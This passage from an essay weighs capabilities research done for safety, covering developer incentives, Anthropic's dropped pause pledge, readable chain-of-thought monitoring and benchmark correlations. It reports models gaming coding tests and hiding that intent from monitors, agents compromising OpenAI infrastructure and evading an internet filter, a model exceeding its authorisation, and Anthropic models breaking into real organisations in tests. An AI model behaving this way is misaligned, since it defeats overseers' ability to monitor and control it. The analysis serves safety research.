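If motives are a reason to distrust AI developers, they are also a reason to distrust their critics. One commenter pointed out that Ngo's contrarian posts had won him many upvotes, and probably more respect than he had at OpenAI. Ngo acknowledges that he recommends sacrifices while having money and prestige from his time at OpenAI, and that this should make people more sceptical of him and his advice.

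Marks thinks Ngo overrates anyone's ability to recognise real scientific progress through argument alone, and so is likely to fall for intellectual fads. Marks prefers practical applications because they help show which insights are real. Ngo says he is making a lot of progress on the theory of how agents reason, and he believes this research is what the field needs. That belief could be convenient for someone who enjoys theory, just as believing that the field needs bigger models is convenient for someone who enjoys engineering.

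People who campaign for a pause have motives too. A co-leader of PauseAI Germany, who had given up a paid job for the work, wrote that while composing a comment he noticed himself thinking about how it might bring him status and money. He soon thought of a reason why this would also help other people. Campaigners can also choose convenient counterfactuals, such as assuming that governments would enforce a pause fairly and that researchers would use the time well. Ngo, who admires the movement, worries that politicians could pass a "pause" bill that in practice lets only one favoured company continue.

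Even if we are equally suspicious of everyone, some mistakes are more serious than others. A theorist who is wrong has usually wasted some years, but if a capabilities researcher is wrong about a powerful new method, other people may use it for as long as AI exists. A mistaken pause could delay cures for diseases, but a government could end it. When two arguments seem equally likely to be rationalisations, it makes sense to set a higher standard for the one whose failure nobody could undo.

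### Reasoning that other people can check

One of Ngo's critics drew a different lesson from the danger of rationalisation, arguing that if people can't trust their own judgement, they should rely more on standard methods, such as those of economics, because others can check their work. The critic compared this to the Calvinists, who believed that human nature was thoroughly corrupt and so preferred a systematic, literal reading of the Bible. On this view, judgements about someone's virtue or integrity are a poor safeguard, because people disagree about what the virtues are and how much each one matters.

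Ngo is more suspicious of economic reasoning, at least about the small effects of one person's choice. He thinks people used to it can very easily fool themselves when other people's decisions depend on their own. The critic admitted that their approaches were so different that at least one of them might be pushing in exactly the wrong direction.

Both have a point, because a formal model limits only some kinds of self-deception. Anyone can check that Soares's 25-year problems won't fit into 24 years, but the algebra can't show that alignment contains any 25-year problems. Someone can still choose inputs that give the answer they want, but opponents can see those inputs and try others, which is harder to do with an informal argument about buying time.

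Measurements make it even harder to reach the conclusion one wants. One of the researchers behind *Safetywashing* reported in the comments on Ngo's essay that about half the safety benchmarks the team tested were highly correlated with general capability. Many of those benchmarks probably came with a plausible verbal explanation of why they measured safety. The researchers think such explanations have been a poor guide to how AI behaves.

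### When to distrust a convincing argument

Sometimes a person should not act on an argument even if they can find no mistake in it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). He read crank books on ancient history, such as Immanuel Velikovsky's, and found them convincing. Then he found the rebuttals convincing, until he read the replies to them. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this subject, so the fact that an argument convinced him was no evidence that it was true, and he would do better to keep his original beliefs.

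Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most matters, but not when clever people have carefully constructed an argument in a field he knows little about. He also notes that intelligent people who can't refute the argument that we live in a computer simulation rarely change their lives because of it, and he thinks this is to their credit.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, turned a similar caution into a way of making decisions. In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he describes *sequence thinking* as following one chain of assumptions to its conclusion, usually with a best guess at each step. *Cluster thinking* means looking at a decision from several angles and limiting how much any very uncertain one can count.

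Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long argument suggests a capability project would do 100 units of good. Four other considerations, including the results of similar projects and a simple rule against building things one thinks could kill everyone, each suggest 2 units of harm. The total is +92, because the long argument outweighs the other four considerations combined. If the long argument is capped at 5 units because it is uncertain, the total is −3.

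Karnofsky thinks sequence thinking is better for finding and explaining new ideas, and cluster thinking is better for final decisions. But people who use cluster thinking rarely write down how much weight they give to each angle. Someone could limit an unwelcome argument to 5 units of weight and allow a welcome one 50, and nobody else would know. Setting the limits before working out what they imply would help.

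Two comparisons in the discussion of *What just happened?* show considerations that cluster thinking might weigh. Ngo compares people who advance AI for the sake of safety to an investor who says the whole stock market is a bubble, but offers to invest your money while prices rise and sell before they fall. This can work, but it depends on what other investors do, and by buying now the investor makes the bubble bigger. A commenter compares such projects to throwing things on a bonfire to make it smaller. A rock or an ice cube might help, but if you don't know what somebody has thrown, you should expect a bigger fire.

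Ngo replied that people also disagree about what counts as the bonfire. Campaigners for a pause might count everyone on good terms with the AI companies as part of it, while he thinks safety staff at Anthropic count only people advancing capabilities elsewhere. So even a common-sense comparison lets people choose the definition that supports the conclusion they want.

In 2008, the warning that a computer program might one day kill everyone was a long, strange argument that most sensible people rejected. Anyone who knew little about the subject and strictly followed Alexander's advice would have ignored it. So people who took that argument seriously can't dismiss the case for a capability project just because it is also long and strange.

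They can still ask what each argument requires them to do. Someone who listened to the warning in 2008 might have read more about it, funded a few researchers or raised the subject with a government, and could have stopped if the warning turned out to be wrong. A team with a clever argument for a capability project can be similarly cautious by asking critics to look for the missing premise or running a small private experiment. But the team can't take back a method once it's published, so it should have several reasons to publish that don't all depend on the same guess about what everyone else will do.

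## Do incentives and safety conditions hold once the work succeeds?

One of the five claims behind capabilities research for safety is that people will keep its safety conditions, and that claim has to stay true after the work succeeds. People make these promises before the new capability has earned anyone money. By the time the promises matter, they may have customers, employees, shareholders and rivals, most of whom give them reasons to continue the work.

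### The rising price of stopping

Anthropic's accounts show how quickly stopping can become more expensive. The table gives its *run rate*, a projection of annual revenue that companies usually calculate by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve.

| Date | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| April 2026 | Over $30 billion |
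| May 2026 | Over $47 billion |
| October 2026 | $80 billion (outside estimate) |

*Anthropic Revenue Hit 14 Billion Run Rate by February 2026* (Walker, 2026) gives the figures for January 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic announced the two figures after January 2025, and the one for the end of 2025, in statements collected by Willison (2026). The October figure is an estimate from Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

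Anthropic's actual revenue grew just as sharply, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026). Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026).

If a pause had delayed Anthropic's growth by three months, so that it earned no more in the third quarter than in the second, the company would have lost $5.4 billion. Turning away every customer in the first half of 2025 would have lost it only $1.16 billion. Customers could keep using existing models during a pause in training, so the real loss might be smaller, or might come later when customers moved to a rival with something better.

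Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) explains that the company's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the money. A small laboratory that stops training can rent fewer computers, but Anthropic would still have to pay for data centres it ordered in the expectation of growth. Its growth has already slowed, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that the company returned to an operating loss.

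Success brings in new people too. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, after growing by about 170 per cent in a year, so well over half had joined during that year. They joined a company that was already selling AI on a huge scale, and some may never have heard what its founders intended in 2021.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the combined stakes of Dario Amodei and six co-founders at nearly $150 billion, based on the offer price. A 10 per cent fall from that price would cost them about $15 billion. They have pledged to give away most of their wealth, which makes greed a less likely motive, but planning to spend a fortune on good causes is also a reason to protect it. Some investors had already wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, according to Axios'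 *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), although another investor defended the warnings as credible.

A good counterargument is that a rich company can afford to wait, whereas a start-up that pauses for six months may go bankrupt. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that at the end of June 2026 Anthropic had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, and that its share sale then raised a record $81.3 billion. On the day of the trading debut, Amodei said that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing".

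Cash would let Anthropic survive a long pause, but it wouldn't stop customers and researchers from leaving for a rival that kept going. AI companies also now depend on their own models. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. At OpenAI, the internal channels where researchers used to ask colleagues for help have gone quiet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A company that stopped using its strongest models would slow almost all its other work, including much of its safety research.

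That dependence also weakens employees, who might help enforce a promise by threatening to leave. In a comment on *What just happened?*, Marks expects their influence to shrink rapidly as AI becomes more useful for research. He does not think staff pressure has mattered much at Anthropic, because he has found its leaders generally responsive to good arguments. If he is right about both, the company's promises increasingly depend on the judgement of a few leaders.

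### No credit for waiting

Holding back capabilities ideas costs researchers money and rarely earns them respect. Jan Kulveit, a member of the Prague group that kept quiet about its ideas for making language models better at working on their own, wrote in a comment on Ngo's essay that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He thinks that if the group had published and developed those ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and more famous. Instead, it struggled to keep people and raise money.

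Kulveit later added that the group's funding had increased in 2026 and that it was growing reasonably fast. Another commenter found records of about $2 million in grants. So withholding the ideas did not ruin the group, but Kulveit still thinks it earned the group little.

He made a related point about Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom many people admire for how he left the company and warned the public about it. A wiser Kokotajlo might never have joined, but then hardly anyone would have listened to him. Another commenter noticed the same problem with researchers who avoid AI companies altogether, since outsiders usually can't tell whether they turned down a job or would never have been offered one.

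One researcher who replied to Kulveit thought he could earn ten times as much working on capabilities. He said he wanted not to die much more than he wanted a few million dollars, and that a group in Kulveit's position should obviously accept trouble with funding. Kulveit answered that most people cannot keep this up.

Others looked for ways to give credit. One suggested publishing a *hash* of a withheld idea, a short code that anyone can compute from the text but nobody can use to recover it. Once other people discovered the idea, its first inventor could reveal the text and prove they had it earlier. Someone who had considered doing this objected that showing an early idea was good takes a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments. Another commenter thought having the idea was only a small part of making an advance. Someone else proposed blaming people for harmful work instead, since anyone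 can claim credit for things they didn't do.

Ngo expects groups that reward restraint to achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small. Such groups exist; Habryka says that having worked on capabilities at a leading company badly damages a person's reputation among the people around him. But money may make these groups harder to maintain. One commenter guessed that if Anthropic gave away $5 billion, it would benefit people who already had status or knew the donors. Researchers who hope for a grant may hesitate to criticise the company whose success would pay for it.

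### Ideas that people kept to themselves

Withholding an idea can work only if the delay is long enough to matter and the people who know the idea don't use it themselves. Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became common. But players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, had found in 2020 that the model did sums better when a character explained the steps. Google researchers published a paper on the technique in January 2022, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

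Her silence therefore gained at most the time until the Google paper, and probably much less, because other people were already posting examples. An earlier start on prompting might not have brought reasoning models forward by the same amount, because developers also needed stronger models and a way to train them to reason. Still, if her silence delayed those models by even a week, it achieved something with very little downside for anyone else.

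OpenAI's scaling-laws paper showed that a language model's errors fall predictably as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. This gave companies reason to think that spending more would probably pay off. Ngo originally cited the paper as evidence that Amodei would not hold back even something that obviously sped up AI, but withdrew the claim after commenters supplied evidence against it. OpenAI apparently held the paper for about six months before publishing it in January 2020.

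The delay may have kept other companies from investing sooner, but it did not stop OpenAI from using the results. Only four months after the scaling-laws paper, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. Holding back the results for six months could have slowed the field while increasing OpenAI's lead. Whether that was good for safety depends on how OpenAI used the lead.

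The Machine Intelligence Research Institute went furthest in withholding its work. From 2018 it kept new research private by default, because it worried that a better understanding of intelligence would help people build dangerous AI. Two years later, its leaders said the research had made disappointing progress. The secrecy probably had little effect on the speed of AI development, because there was no breakthrough to hide, but it prevented outsiders from finding mistakes in the work or building on it.

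Ngo also praises Anthropic for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. Anthropic had trained a first version in 2022 but kept it for research. If it had released a chatbot that summer, the commercial race might have begun a few months earlier. OpenAI started the race that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed it by months at most, though that may have been the longest delay one company could achieve.

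Sam Marks's experience shows how the reasons for secrecy can change. He now publishes less of his safety research, which he thinks may be a bad sign. Some of the unpublished work is routine and deals with problems specific to Anthropic's systems. But to publish anything that made models more valuable, he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the commercial race or who worry about speeding up competitors.

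Companies have both commercial and safety reasons to keep a method secret. But the company still uses the method, and other developers may miss out on a way of making their AI safer. Ngo compared this with research on weapons targeting, which would also be difficult to publish. Marks would like rules requiring companies to devote a large amount of computing power to research they must share.

### A fifth of the computers

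In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured. This was meant to keep safety research from always losing out to upcoming products when computing power was allocated.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share of computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups.

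The wording would have weakened the promise even if OpenAI had kept it. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled its supply every year. After four years it would have 1,600 units, but the team's share would still be 20, or 1.25 per cent of the total. OpenAI could also spread the 20 per cent over the four years, so employees could disagree about how much the team should have had by any given month, and nobody outside the company could check how much it had received.

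### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic is often accused of breaking a promise not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, but exactly what it promised is hard to establish. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a public statement from March 2023, it said that it generally did not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it would be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities. It did not promise to stay behind its rivals, and it argued in the same document that serious safety research requires the most advanced models.

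A year later Anthropic released Claude 3 and claimed that its best version beat GPT-4 on many tests. People outside the company then said its leaders had privately given them the impression that it would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a release. Ngo complains that Amodei never publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic would not advance capabilities. Ngo thinks that if he had, employees and other alignment researchers could have responded when Anthropic changed course. As far as Ngo knows, no employee has publicly resigned over the change.

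The evidence supports calling this an intention that some people relied on rather than a commitment that Anthropic made to everyone. Misleading anyone in private would still be wrong. A donor, a new employee and a journalist may each have heard a different version, and Anthropic could abandon every version without changing its published rules.

### Tied to a mast with a loose rope

Anthropic's pledge to pause training was more definite. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels and listed the protections each level required. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its models improved faster than its protections. The pledge was meant to ensure that protections were in place before models became dangerous, as Bostrom had recommended, whatever customers and investors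 wanted at the time.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a critic who says Anthropic employees assured him more than a dozen times that the company's policy "binds them to a mast". But the essay also notes that the first version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's main argument was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also said that dangerous capabilities had proved hard to measure clearly and that governments had been slow to act. It replaced the pledge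 with published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

The argument about rivals is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it just as easily in 2023. A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, since a company with a long lead loses little by pausing. Under the new policy, the commitment is weakest when rivals are close. Anthropic did not break its word in a legal sense, because it had reserved the right to revise the policy, but the people who described the commitment as a mast gave a misleading impression of how firm it was.

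Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast when it made the change, which fits the worry about incentives but doesn't prove that money was the reason. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its commitment to safety has not changed.

When the company's shares began trading in November, Amodei promised that it would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and take whatever time it needed to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. He also said Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This seems stronger than the February policy because it has no exception for a close race. However, Anthropic decides for itself when it is confident enough, and the promise does not cover what happens if a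 rival is about to overtake it.

### Keeping the model's reasoning readable

Marks and Christiano both defended language models partly because people can read the reasoning a model writes out as it works through a problem. That defence depends on developers not training the reasoning to look good. If a model is penalised for writing "I will cheat on this test", it may learn to cheat without writing that it will.

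When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it said that it could not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users if it wanted to use the text for monitoring. It also hid the raw reasoning from customers, citing commercial advantage as one reason. Hiding the reasoning made the condition on training easier to keep, because customers could not complain about text they never saw and rivals could not train their own models on it.

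OpenAI researchers tested the danger in 2025. Their model sometimes cheated while learning to program, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing the task. A weaker model that read its reasoning caught much more of this cheating than one that saw only its actions. When the researchers penalised the original model for thinking about cheating, it cheated less at first, but with more training it went back to cheating often and mostly stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. They advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning, even if that meant accepting some bad behaviour in the meantime.

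That July, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations jointly called readable reasoning a valuable but fragile opportunity, and asked developers to consider how their training choices affect it.

By 2026 both leading companies had accidentally given their scoring systems access to some of their models' reasoning during training. Anthropic reported that a technical error gave its scoring code access to the reasoning in about 8 per cent of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the error also affected earlier models. OpenAI found that it had graded some reasoning, though its own analysis found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor.

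These failures were accidents, and the companies disclosed them. That is encouraging, because it suggests the developers still wanted to keep the condition. But good intentions are not enough when training involves thousands of automated tasks written by different teams. A company needs software that checks every scoring system for this mistake before training. The condition will also become harder to keep if developers find that models can reason faster or more cheaply in numbers that nobody can read.

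### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some work in 2026. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that supplies separate computing environments for training, then restored it with restrictions. Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release stopped for two weeks, according to The Next Web.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "critical" ability in cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules that dates mostly from 2023, requires stronger safeguards at that level. OpenAI slowed the release and paused internal work that did not meet tighter controls. It held its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 3 September it began giving selected customers a version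 of the model that refuses advanced requests about hacking.

OpenAI wrote the rule when such abilities were hypothetical, and three years later it still applied the rule to a valuable product. This is the best evidence in the record that a safety condition can hold after the work succeeds. The delay was short, though, and The Next Web observes that OpenAI's computing power "moved rather than stopped" during it. Such a pause gives people time to fix a particular danger, but it may not slow AI development much overall.

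Axios reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it. The company had sensible reasons, since it now had real incidents to learn from. But a developer that revises a rule just as the rule begins to cost money can weaken it and call the change an update.

Another incident, on 20 September, led to a wider pause. An agent in training got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), reported that OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

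OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This was a bigger sacrifice than moving computers from one job to another, because OpenAI gave up a launch while rivals were releasing new models and investors were beginning to look to it as the next big public offering.

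Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, explains that the company then stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause, so a company without such a pledge may still stop when something has plainly gone wrong.

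All these pauses followed an incident or an alarming test result, and some protected the companies themselves, since an agent that attacks its developer's infrastructure is a problem for the business as well as for humanity. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of how companies would respond to a danger that is still hidden, or to one that would harm everybody except their customers. They are also only a few months old, whereas Anthropic's pause pledge lasted more than two years before the company dropped it.

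### When somebody else leaves the condition out

A developer can keep all its promises and still fail, because they don't bind other developers. After OpenAI released o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its own reasoning model, R1. In January 2025 it published the method and let anyone download the model. OpenAI had said it could not score its model's reasoning for harmlessness during training without spoiling its ability to monitor the model. DeepSeek had made no promise to avoid this, and in the last stage of training it scored R1's whole response for harmlessness, including the reasoning.

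The same thing can happen inside a company. Christiano wanted human feedback to lead to better ways of supervising AI, but product teams could use the technique without doing the research that was supposed to follow. Nobody had to break a rule for the technique to spread faster than its original purpose.

Secrecy is harder to maintain than some other safety conditions, because one leak makes the other developers' silence almost useless. Suppose five developers know a dangerous method, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it secret in any year. If their chances are independent, the probability that the method stays secret is about 59 per cent for one year and about 21 per cent for three years.

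Readable reasoning depends less on every developer cooperating. If one of five developers makes its own model's reasoning unreadable, the other four can still read theirs. The world is less safe than if all five had kept the condition, but each of the four still benefits from keeping it. A promise to stay behind the frontier falls in between, since a single company that keeps it may delay progress a little but can't prevent the others from racing.

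### Which conditions lasted

The conditions that held best did not require anyone to make sacrifices year after year for an uncertain benefit to the world. Readable reasoning helps developers find faults in their own products. The pauses ended when OpenAI and Anthropic were satisfied with their repairs, but a promise not to push the frontier has no natural end, and keeping it requires a larger sacrifice each time a rival releases a model.

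A clear trigger also helped. OpenAI's framework specified a level of ability, and the company had tests that could show a model might have reached it. Private assurances about the frontier left everyone to decide for themselves what counted as "meaningful". The 20 per cent pledge had a number but no schedule or outside inspector, and a precise figure is not much use unless somebody can check it and has the power to object.

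Conditions that depended on competitors were fragile even when the people who wrote them were sincere. A company can use a clause about competitors to avoid a pointless sacrifice, but nearly every successful AI company has a competitor close behind. It would be more useful to get competitors to accept the same condition before it requires a sacrifice, and to have an outside body decide when they must stop.

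The imaginary team that wanted to license its method only to auditors could apply this before starting work. It could give the licence to an independent body that the team's employer could not overrule, and have that body publish a list of users. Managers would then be unable to put the method into a general coding assistant just because of a bad financial quarter. Rivals might still discover the method independently, so the team would also have to estimate how long its control would last.

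If the team can't make such an arrangement, it should not rely on the condition in its safety argument. It should ask whether the method would still do more good than harm if every AI company could use it for whatever paid best.

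## How can the argument be checked against outcomes?

The claim that a method would do good in every company's hands is a prediction, and people can check at least parts of it against what happens. They can measure how much the method improves a safety score and how much it improves general ability. They can also write down what they expect before they start, so they can't later claim to have expected something else. Neither check will show how the world would have gone without the project, which is usually what they most want to know.

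### Does a safety score measure anything besides ability?

In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues examined whether popular safety benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, measure anything besides general ability. They used 26 chat models, trained to hold conversations, and 27 base models.

They first collected each model's results on twelve ordinary tests of ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles. They then rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. Otherwise, tests with widely varying scores would have counted for more than the rest.

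Next they combined the twelve results into one number using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighting that spreads the models out as much as possible. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled results and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, its capabilities score is

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where the squares of the weights add up to 1. This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models and 78 per cent among the base models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and a tiny Qwen model scored −7.56.

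Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by this score, ranked them again by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two orders matched. If no models tie, the measure they used, Spearman's correlation, is

1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Take five models that come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th for ability and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th for safety. Four of them are one place out, so D is 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80 per cent. Identical orders give 100 per cent and exactly opposite orders give −100 per cent.

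The maths sections of two American college entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of about 82 per cent. The ability tests for chat models correlated with each other at 67.5 per cent on average. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with ability tests is probably measuring much the same thing. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models, with each benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

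| Safety area | What the benchmark tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical knowledge | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Truthfulness | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Alignment with preferences | Giving conversational answers that people like | 78.7% |
| Scalable oversight | Answering very hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Bias | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
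| Calibration | Being as confident as accuracy justifies | 20.1% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| Biological weapons | Lacking knowledge that could help an attacker | −87.5% |

(For calibration, the comparison is with accuracy on a single general-knowledge test, not with the combined score.)

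A company could therefore raise its truthfulness score just by training a bigger model. But more capable chat models were more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Anyone who finds a way to reduce sycophancy can therefore more credibly claim a gain that ordinary progress would not have brought.

These results are hard to guess in advance. In machine ethics, for example, more capable models did better on a benchmark for recognising moral considerations, but they tended to do slightly worse on one that uses text adventure games to test for power-seeking and harmful behaviour.

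Even for a single property, the choice of formula can affect which model looks better. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the truth, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better, and the score is the sum of two parts, one for poor calibration and one for inaccuracy. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always says it is 60 per cent sure, while another is right 90 per cent of the time and always says it is 98 per cent sure. The second model is overconfident, but it gets the better score, about 0.10 against 0.24, because it is more accurate.

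| Model | Poor calibration | Inaccuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | (0.60 − 0.60)² = 0 | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident | (0.98 − 0.90)² = 0.0064 | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 | 0.0964 |

The overconfident model gets the better score only because it answers more questions correctly. Among chat models, the Brier score correlated 95.5 per cent with accuracy. The 20.1 per cent in the earlier table comes from using only the calibration part of the score, as Ren and colleagues recommend.

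### What a correlation leaves out

These figures describe differences between models and can't show what any one project caused. Suppose a safety score usually rises by 4 points for every point of general ability. A team trains a model in a new way, and the model's ability rises from 2 to 2.5 while its safety score rises from 58 to 64. The extra ability would account for 2 of those 6 points, and the new method might account for the other 4. To check, the team would have to give a second copy of the model the same amount of ordinary training and compare the scores.

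The half point of ability is a capabilities externality, a side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure. Even after measuring it, the team would not know how much sooner dangerous AI might arrive because of it. Some safety researchers would rather avoid such side effects altogether, and think this is easy in more than a dozen lines of research. A weaker requirement is that safety improve faster than ability as models grow. A method that adds the same 4 points to every model is useful, but one that adds more to larger models would help most with the systems people are afraid of.

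A high correlation with capabilities suggests that the property a benchmark measures will improve as models become more capable. This counts against a project whose supporters say its benefit would not have come without it, but it doesn't make the property unimportant. Ren and colleagues think safety researchers should leave such problems to general progress and work on those that will remain, which assumes the improvement will arrive before anyone needs it. A low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good, since a test scored by tossing coins would also have a correlation near zero.

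A benchmark may also be useful for more than ranking models. Researchers in scalable oversight could test whether a person with no scientific training can use one model's help to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model's own score would then matter much less. Ren and colleagues doubt that people will stick to such careful uses. One bias test included some easy questions purely for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on those questions as a measure of safety, even though they had a correlation of 76.8 per cent with ability.

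The results date from 2024, and correlations change as models do. One benchmark consists of trick questions that its makers chose because they fooled the best models of the time. It may once have measured something distinct from ability, but by 2024 its correlation with ability was 81.5 per cent. One of Ngo's readers asked for figures for the models of 2025 and 2026, which can reason at length and carry out long tasks on their own. Anyone who relies on one of these benchmarks now should measure its correlation with ability again.

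### Writing the prediction down first

Most of the case for a capability project concerns rivals, employers and timing, which no benchmark covers. On these questions, Ngo wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decision depends on, and to say so if events disprove those beliefs or their reasons change. He thinks individuals should do this in their own names, because nobody has to answer personally for a group statement.

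Ngo has tried to make his own work checkable. He argues that research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the researchers have integrity, and he invites readers to watch whether he sticks to that standard. He also says he will reconsider his plans if he hasn't made significant progress by the end of the year. The deadline comes without a definition of significant progress, and Ngo would be judging his own work.

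A reader came closer to a proper record by offering a bet on Ngo's claim that Anthropic can't reliably track whether its models are deceiving it. The reader offered $90 against $10 that people will eventually agree no technique of this era came close to doing so, with Ryan Greenblatt judging the bet in 30 years. Someone else was willing to take the same side, then became less sure about the odds, partly because the claim was probably too loosely defined. The bet would also be settled much too late to help anyone choosing a project now.

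A more useful record could fit on one page. The table shows an example for the invented team that wants to license its method for handling very long records to safety auditors only. The team fills it in before starting work in January 2027.

| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Benefit | Auditors with the method will find at least 35 of 50 newly planted faults, and auditors without it no more than 28 |
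| Side effect | Engineers with the method will finish AI development tasks no more than 5 per cent faster |
| Alternative | Nobody else will release a similar method before October |
| Date | 31 December 2027 |
| Measure | The judges choose at random which auditors and engineers get the method |
| Stopping condition | The team stops work and withdraws the licences if engineers become more than 10 per cent faster, or if its employer decides to put the method into a product |
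| Dangerous findings | Two named people hold the full method, and the team publishes results without explaining how it works |
| Judges | Three people who receive no money from the employer, including one known opponent of the project |

In December, auditors with the method find 38 faults and those without it find 27, but the engineers are 14 per cent faster. A rival also released a similar method in June, which reduces both the project's benefit and its harm. Without a record, the team could announce the 38 faults and say that the faster engineering was coming anyway. But anyone can check the record and see that the team was right about the auditors, was wrong about the engineers and the rival, and agreed to stop.

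The 10 per cent limit is a judgement, because the 14 per cent comes from one group of engineers on one set of tasks, and nobody can convert it precisely into months of AI progress. A team could make predictions so easy that it couldn't fail, so the judges should approve the page before work begins. They should also insist on a clear stopping condition, since AI companies have kept promises with clear triggers better than vague promises.

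The entry on dangerous findings has to come early for a similar reason. A critic of work on conceptual reasoning wants researchers to have a policy for dangerous information before they find any. After an exciting discovery, a team's members have careers to think about and may find publication easier to justify. If the page itself would reveal too much, the team can publish a hash of it and release the text later, so that readers can check that nobody changed the predictions.

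### Asking people who might object

Colleagues may not be critical enough to judge a project. While working on *What just happened?*, Ngo discovered that he had once strongly downvoted a post by Adam Shimi about the alignment community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He thinks he was afraid that the community would alienate OpenAI. A person who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 remembers the company advising researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism. It took months of internal argument to relax this guidance.

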